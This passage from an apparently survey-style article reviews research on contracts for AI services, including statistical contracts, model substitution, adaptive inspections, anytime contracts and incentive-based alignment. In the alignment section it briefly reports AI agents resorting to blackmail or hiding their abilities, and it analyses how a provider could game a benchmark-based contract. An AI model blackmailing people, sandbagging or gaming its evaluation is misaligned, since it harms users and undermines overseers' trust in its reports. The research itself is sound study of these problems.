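A real inspection can't be made arbitrarily vague, so Babichenko and colleagues also limit the noise. They order the actions and require each signal to lie within k steps of the true action. The regulator can then induce an action only if every run of 2k + 1 neighbouring actions contains one whose surplus is no larger than that action's. At k = 0 the principal sees everything and only the best action can be induced. As k grows, worse actions become possible. If there are also caps on how often particular actions may produce particular signals, even deciding whether an action can be induced is NP-complete. Talgam-Cohen gives the title of Zabarnyi's prize-winning thesis as *Information Design in the 21st Century: A CS Perspective*.

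### Contracts as statistical tests

Before they wrote about contracts together, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld studied people who try to influence an algorithm's decision about them. Loan applicants, for example, may open extra credit cards to look more reliable, and the bank can allow for this if it can predict their behavior. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) found that the bank is often worse off if it keeps its rule secret. Applicants then guess the rule from other people's results and change the wrong things, and the bank misjudges them because it planned for well-informed applicants.

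In simulated responses based on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Under a secret rule, the bank rejects some people it would have accepted under an open one, including qualified applicants. Secrecy can also help the bank in some cases.

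*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies firms that buy machine learning from others. Suppose a hospital pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts patients into those to admit and those to treat as outpatients. Careful labelling of training data is expensive, and the hospital can't see how much of it the provider did. It can only test the finished classifier on its own examples.

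The hospital also has a fixed budget, so Saig and colleagues look for the contract with the smallest *maximum* payment. Suppose there are two levels of effort and no payment may exceed B. The hospital rewards careful work most strongly by paying the full B for every result that careful work makes more likely, and nothing for the rest. Careful work then increases the provider's chance of payment by D, the total variation distance between the distributions of results under the two levels of effort. As with the bonuses for teams, the smallest B that motivates careful work is its extra cost divided by D.

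In this example, careful work costs a provider 3 more than careless work and raises the probability of passing a test from 0.5 to 0.8. The table shows what the hospital has to pay if it runs one, two or three independent tests.

| Tests | Hospital pays after | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Payment needed | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pass | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
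| 2 | Two passes | 0.64 | 0.25 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 3 | At least two passes | 0.896 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 3 | Three passes | 0.512 | 0.125 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

With one test, the bonus must be 3/0.3 = 10. With two, it is 3/0.39, or about 7.7, and the hospital pays it less often. The third test barely lowers the maximum payment, but it shows that minimizing the maximum is different from minimizing the average. Raising the allowed maximum from 7.6 to 7.8 cuts the hospital's average payment from 6.8 to 4.0.

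The payment rule is the likelihood-ratio test, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 to be the best way to decide which of two distributions produced a result. Such a test can err by accepting careless work or rejecting careful work. With two tests in the example, these errors have probabilities 0.25 and 0.36, which sum to 0.61, and D is 1 minus that sum, or 0.39. Saig and colleagues prove that a contract has the smallest maximum payment exactly when its payment rule, divided by B, is a test with the smallest sum of errors. A contract of this form is called a statistical contract.

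Holmström had already observed that an optimal contract resembles statistical inference. The new theorem shows that the resemblance is exact for a principal with a budget. It also shows that the payment becomes very large if the test's errors sum to nearly 1.

With more than two levels of effort, the best contract may need several different payments, and finding the best contract that pays either B or nothing is NP-hard. If better results always point to more data and extra data has diminishing returns in a suitable sense, the hospital only needs to pay B for any accuracy above some threshold.

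Saig and colleagues tested this on a public database of learning curves, which record how accurate a classifier becomes as its training set grows. They focused on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and calculated the provider's best response to each contract rather than observing real providers. Across learning methods and effort targets, threshold contracts were optimal in more than 85 percent of cases. Requiring a simple contract generally raised the necessary budget by less than 1 percent. Larger test sets made contracts cheaper, consistent with the theory.

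Methods that needed the same amount of work cost different amounts to delegate. A neural network and a method based on decision trees each needed about 362 examples to reach 74 percent accuracy, but the tree-based method cost less to delegate. At 94 percent accuracy, where both needed about 23,170 examples, the tree-based method cost far more. The cost depends on how clearly the results distinguish the intended effort from a little less.

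They also tested contracts for a hospital that has to estimate the learning curve from a small pilot sample. A hospital that underestimated the achievable accuracy lost only a little. Even a slight overestimate did serious damage, because the provider saw no realistic chance of payment and trained on the smallest dataset allowed. A hospital using such a contract should therefore err toward setting the accuracy required for payment too low.

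### Paying for text when costs are unknown

Companies that sell text from language models usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. The customer can't see which model produced the text, so the company can use a cheaper one and blame weak answers on chance. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, proposed paying according to an automatic quality score instead. The formula above requires the difference in cost between the models, but the customer doesn't know what each one costs the company to run.

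Their solution uses an upper bound. If the customer knows only that the best model costs at most 3 more than the cheapest alternative, the payments in the table work for every smaller difference too. She may overpay, but by a limited amount. If the true differences all lie between 2 and 3, the maximum payment is at most one and a half times what a fully informed customer would need.

Saig and colleagues prove that the best of these cost-robust contracts are again scaled statistical tests, even with any number of cheaper models. The test has to work against whichever cheaper model, or mixture of them, is hardest to tell from the best one. To minimise the maximum payment, the customer chooses the test with the smallest sum of errors, as before. To minimise the average payment, she chooses the test with the smallest ratio between the chance of accepting a cheaper model's work and the chance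 of accepting the best model's. With two tests in the example, this ratio is 0.25/0.64, or about 0.39, and the average payment is 3/(1 − 0.39), the same 4.9 as before.

They used Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and assumed the customer wants the largest. They estimated running costs from energy use, so the dollar amounts are rough. The models were tested on two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, where code either passes its tests or fails. When the customer did not know the costs, the required payment rose by about 15 percent on both sets. The contract for MBPP was more expensive even though its problems are easier, because the smaller models did nearly as well as the largest one and were harder to detect.

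For conversation, which is harder to grade, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 had scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. They required that payment never decrease as the score rose, and compared the price of robustness, in dollars per million tokens, for two aims.

| Aim | Costs known | Costs unknown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average payment | 4.19 | 4.82 | 15% |
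| Smallest maximum payment | 6.16 | 6.63 | 7.6% |

(The paper gives the last increase as 1.7 percent, which doesn't match its own amounts.) The contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for the middle scores, and extra for a 10. The contract with the smallest average payment paid only for top scores, up to 12.2, which might put off a company that dislikes risk. Both contracts require the customer to know how often each model earns each score, and 80 benchmark questions are weak evidence of how often it would do so on the customer's own requests.

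## 2025 and 2026: contracts for AI services and the turn to alignment

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen designed their 2024 contracts to stop providers from secretly answering with a cheaper model (model substitution). *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Will Cai and co-authors tested many detection methods in 2025 and found substitution hard to detect from the answers alone. The remedies Cai and co-authors suggested, such as hardware that certifies which model ran, need the provider's cooperation.

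Paying by quality score removes the motive for cheating, but scoring costs money. Cheap scores are noisy, and noise makes contracts more expensive. Having a person read an answer carefully can cost far more than the answer itself. An adaptive contract starts with a rough, free check and adds a paid, thorough one only if the first gives certain results.

### Paying for a second look

An adaptive contract states which results of the free check trigger an inspection, what the user pays if she doesn't inspect, and what she pays after each possible inspection result.

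Inspection costs can use up everything the user stands to gain. Suppose a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2 to the user, while a worthless model costs nothing to run. The free check reveals nothing, but an inspection that costs the user 1 shows which model ran. To get the good model, she has to spend 1 on the inspection and pay the provider 1, so she keeps nothing, although the first best is 1. Without inspections, a linear contract always leaves the principal a fraction of the first best.

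Once the user has decided which results to inspect, a linear program gives the best payments, but choosing the results is hard. If the free check has twenty possible results, there are more than a million combinations to consider. Saig and colleagues prove that in some optimal contract the user inspects no more results than there are models, so with three models only 1,351 combinations remain.

The problem is also tractable when the two checks are independent, as when a company tests a coding model on two random batches of bugs. If better results always indicate costlier models, the cheapest way to induce the costliest model is to pay for at most one result of the free check and one result of the inspection.

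Outside these cases, it is NP-hard to find a contract within any constant factor of the best one. The proof can be pictured as a map of towns and roads. Each road stands for a way of cheating, and the free check picks a town at random, whatever the provider did. Inspecting that town reveals cheating on any road that meets it. To deter all cheating, the user has to inspect at least one end of every road, and her profit is roughly proportional to the number of towns she can skip. She therefore wants the largest set of towns with no road between any two of them, and finding it is a well-known problem that is hard even to approximate.

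The user can save money by inspecting at random. In the example with the good and the worthless model, she could inspect one job in ten and pay 10 if the good model ran. The provider still expects to receive 1, but inspections cost the user only 0.1 on average, so she keeps 0.9. If she inspects one job in a hundred and pays 100, she keeps 0.99. She can always do better by inspecting less and paying more, so there is no best contract. Contracts with very rare inspections are also useless in practice, because the provider almost never gets paid and the user occasionally owes a huge sum.

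Saig and colleagues show that an optimum exists again under either of two restrictions. Under the first, the user can't commit to an inspection probability, so she inspects at random only if she is indifferent between inspecting and not. Under the second, an inspection can only lower the payment, as when a reviewer finds bugs. Random inspection can still save the user money under either restriction. In one example with three models, the best fixed inspection rule costs her 6.6 on average, while random inspection costs 6.315 under the first restriction and 6.375 under the second.

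### Two studies on benchmark data

To test how much adaptivity might help, Saig and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts that compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The provider chooses among three OpenAI models. The free check tests whether an answer has at least 250 characters, and the inspection compares the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Cost per answer | Share of answers that are short | Short answers that beat the reference | Long answers that beat the reference |
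|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.030 cents | 21% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.028 cents | 10% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 cents | 11% | 46% | 55% |

Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that beat the reference. The payment for length mainly deters the provider from using GPT-3.5, which often gives short answers, and the bonus mainly deters it from using GPT-4o mini. The provider then uses GPT-4o and receives about $0.05 per answer, roughly ten times its cost. The user also spends about $0.03 per answer on inspections and keeps $1.00.

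This is 14 percent more than she gets from the best non-adaptive contract, which pays by length alone. No such contract can induce GPT-4o, because a mixture of the two cheaper models produces short answers just as often at a lower cost. She therefore gets GPT-4o mini, whose answers are worth $0.88 on average. Inspecting every answer would leave her even less, at most $0.78.

These amounts depend on assumptions by Saig and colleagues, who valued an answer that beats the reference at $2, took the inspection cost of $0.30 from the benchmark's figures for human evaluation, and used OpenAI's public prices as the provider's costs. They calculated how a provider would respond to each contract and did not pay a real one. The adaptive contract kept its advantage when they raised or lowered the inspection cost by up to a factor of five. In 100 random redraws of the prompts, it was strictly better about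 90 times, with gains mostly between 1.5 and 21 percent.

Their other study covered six OpenAI models on SWE-bench, where models repair reported bugs in real software. There were two initial tests and eight optional ones. The best contract calls for the extra tests after two passes if tests are cheap, after two failures if they cost more, and not at all if they are expensive enough. Running them after failures costs less because GPT-5, which solves 65 percent of the problems, would fail both initial tests only 12 percent of the time and pass both 42 percent of the time. The study assumes that the user always wants GPT-5, but she might prefer GPT-5 mini, which solved 60 percent for about an eighth of the cost.

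### When the customer can leave at any time

Adaptive contracts cover a single job, but customers usually buy AI services by subscription or per request and can leave at any time. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show that sensible contracts can fail when customers are free to leave. The paper, written at Caltech without Talgam-Cohen, extends the statistical contracts that Saig had developed with her in Israel.

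Suppose the contract pays for each success, and the customer needs only one, such as a proof of a theorem, and then stops. The provider is paid once whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest expected cost per success. On a leaderboard of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 had a success rate of 0.61 and a cost of 27.03, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 0.50 and 8.05. If these figures applied to independent attempts, Opus would need 1.64 attempts on average, at a total cost of 44.3, and Sonnet would need two, at 16.1, so the provider would save 28.2 by using Sonnet. Raising the price per success wouldn't change the provider's choice, because it collects that price once with either model.

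For a job of fixed length, the contract with the lowest average payment pays only if every attempt succeeds. This contract doesn't work if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the record then always contains a failure. The provider never gets paid, so it has no reason to run the better model.

Of the contracts that work for every permitted way of leaving, the one with the smallest maximum payment has the customer pay a fixed sum B when she leaves if the record of results is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. With the success rates above, the provider gets paid if at least about 56 percent of attempts succeeded. As in the earlier statistical contracts, B is the extra cost divided by the total variation distance, but here it is calculated for the way of leaving that makes this ratio largest.

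For the customer who leaves after the first success, the provider gets paid only if the first attempt succeeds. The chance of this is 0.61 with Opus and 0.50 with Sonnet, so B must be at least 28.2/0.11, or about 256. For the customer who leaves after the first failure, the same calculation gives about 436. A contract for both customers must therefore set B to 436, and the customer who wants a single success then pays 266 on average for work that costs 44. An honest provider still goes unpaid 39 percent of the time. A more lenient test would reduce that risk but require an even larger B.

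Velasevic and colleagues give a fast way to compute B when the contract has a maximum length. They also describe an audit for customers who don't know the models' success rates. The auditor places a series of bets that quality will fall short of the promised level, and the provider loses its payment if the winnings grow too large. In their calculations, a contract designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred the provider from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard. All of this assumes that the customer can set the terms, but most subscribers lack the bargaining power to do so.

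### Should we treat AI agents as economic players?

Talgam-Cohen set out a broader position in July 2026 in a chapter written with Nicole Immorlica, an economist and computer scientist at Yale and Microsoft Research. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) advise people who delegate work to AI to think of it as a strategic player with its own incentives, and to pay for outcomes. They argue that paying per token rewards wordiness and that a subscription rewards the provider for skimping on quality. They cite Amazon's suggestion, in its guidance for businesses, to pay a recruiting agent per candidate screened and per hire. They are less sure that the market will adopt such terms, because if a few providers dominate, perhaps only large customers will be able to negotiate them.

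*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget among the phases of a project in which several agents plan, write and revise a program. A language model estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about half, and then about 90 percent, of its potential quality. The method turns these estimates into curves with diminishing returns. A standard algorithm then divides the budget so that the last cent adds the same benefit in every phase that gets money.

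On 150 programming problems, with half the usual budget, this method kept 94.4 percent of the quality that the agents reached without a limit, compared with 88.1 percent when the language model divided the budget itself. The method also did better on a question-answering task, by 9.5 percentage points, but there it split the budget almost equally, which needs no algorithm. These gains come from better planning and don't depend on whether the agents care about money.

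The chapter's argument about alignment depends on Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's assumption that an AI agent maximises the user's payment minus the cost of doing the work. They admit that this rests "to some extent on conflating AI agents with their providers", and add that agents may absorb their providers' goals in training. Their main example is a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to medium. This is reasonable evidence about how a company economises on computing, but much weaker evidence that the model itself had any interest in saving money.

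The difference matters because a contract works by changing what is profitable. In model substitution, a firm decides which model to run, and the firm, not the model, receives the bonus. The bonus can influence the model only indirectly, if the firm trains later versions to earn more, and that training may instill a different goal that happened to coincide with the bonus during training. The chapter also mentions agents that resorted to blackmail or hid their abilities to avoid a user's goal. Outcome-based pay would give the provider a reason to fix such behavior, but the provider would still have to work out how.

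Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that an agent's response to incentives is uncertain and depends on training. They also see this as an advantage, because developers can program or train an agent's objective, while employers can't do this with workers. Contract theory might then help developers choose what to reward in training. But it takes the agent's objective as given, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent has learned the intended one. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also call the rational model "future-proof" because they expect it to describe AI better over time. More capable agents may well pursue their goals more consistently, but those goals needn't have anything to do with money.

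Even an agent that responds to payment will respond to the contract as written, and it is hard to communicate a goal completely. AI agents also lack the built-in common sense and shared standards that help people interpret ambiguous instructions. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, on this problem.

The AlpacaEval contract has a gap of this kind. It pays 3 cents for a long answer, while a short answer from GPT-4o mini earns 18 cents on average. A provider could tell the model to be brief. Even if only one in ten of the shortened answers beat the reference, they would earn 4.7 cents each, and the user would lose about 15 cents per answer after paying for the inspections. The study doesn't cover this because the provider can choose only which of three models to use, not how to instruct it.

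### The alignment workshop, the grants and a paper from Waterloo

Immorlica, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and the economist Alex Smolin organised a workshop on "Incentive-Based AI Alignment" at EC in July 2026, according to the programme from SIGecom, which runs the conference. The call for papers defined alignment broadly, as the correspondence between AI behaviour and human goals. That definition covers both a provider that substitutes a cheaper model and a model with dangerous goals.

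Talgam-Cohen lists a 2026 grant from the Alignment Project, a funding programme led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), but gives no title or amount. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the first round and total funding of £27 million. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

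The Alignment Project specifically asked for work in economic theory. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* expresses the hope that treating AI agents as strategic will produce methods that still work as the agents become more capable. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced that Smolin and Piotr Dworczak had won a separate grant for "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust". The ZEBRA and anytime contracts papers both acknowledge the Alignment Project's support, and neither tries to change the goals a model has learned.

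Researchers outside the group have begun to build on the group's work on contracts for AI services. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026), at the University of Waterloo, describe the 2024 text-generation paper as the closest in spirit to their own. In their version, the provider secretly chooses the model and the number of tokens it spends on a task, and the user pays a fixed share of the value of the result. More tokens improve the result, but with diminishing returns.

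Each model has a minimum share below which the provider won't spend any tokens on it. If only one model is available, the best share for the user to offer is the square root of that minimum. With a minimum of 4 percent, her best offer is 20 percent, and the provider then spends enough tokens to reach 80 percent of the model's highest possible quality.

This can fail when the provider has a second model. Suppose the better model's results are worth at most 80 and its minimum share is 4 percent, while the cheaper model's figures are 60 and 1 percent. If the provider had only the better model, the user would offer 20 percent and keep 51.2. But with both available, the provider prefers the cheaper model until the provider's share reaches about 38 percent, which would leave the user only about 44. She does better by offering 10 percent and accepting the cheaper model, which leaves her 48.6.

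Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of openly available models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then simulated a user and a provider who learned by trial and error, and both settled on choices close to those predicted.
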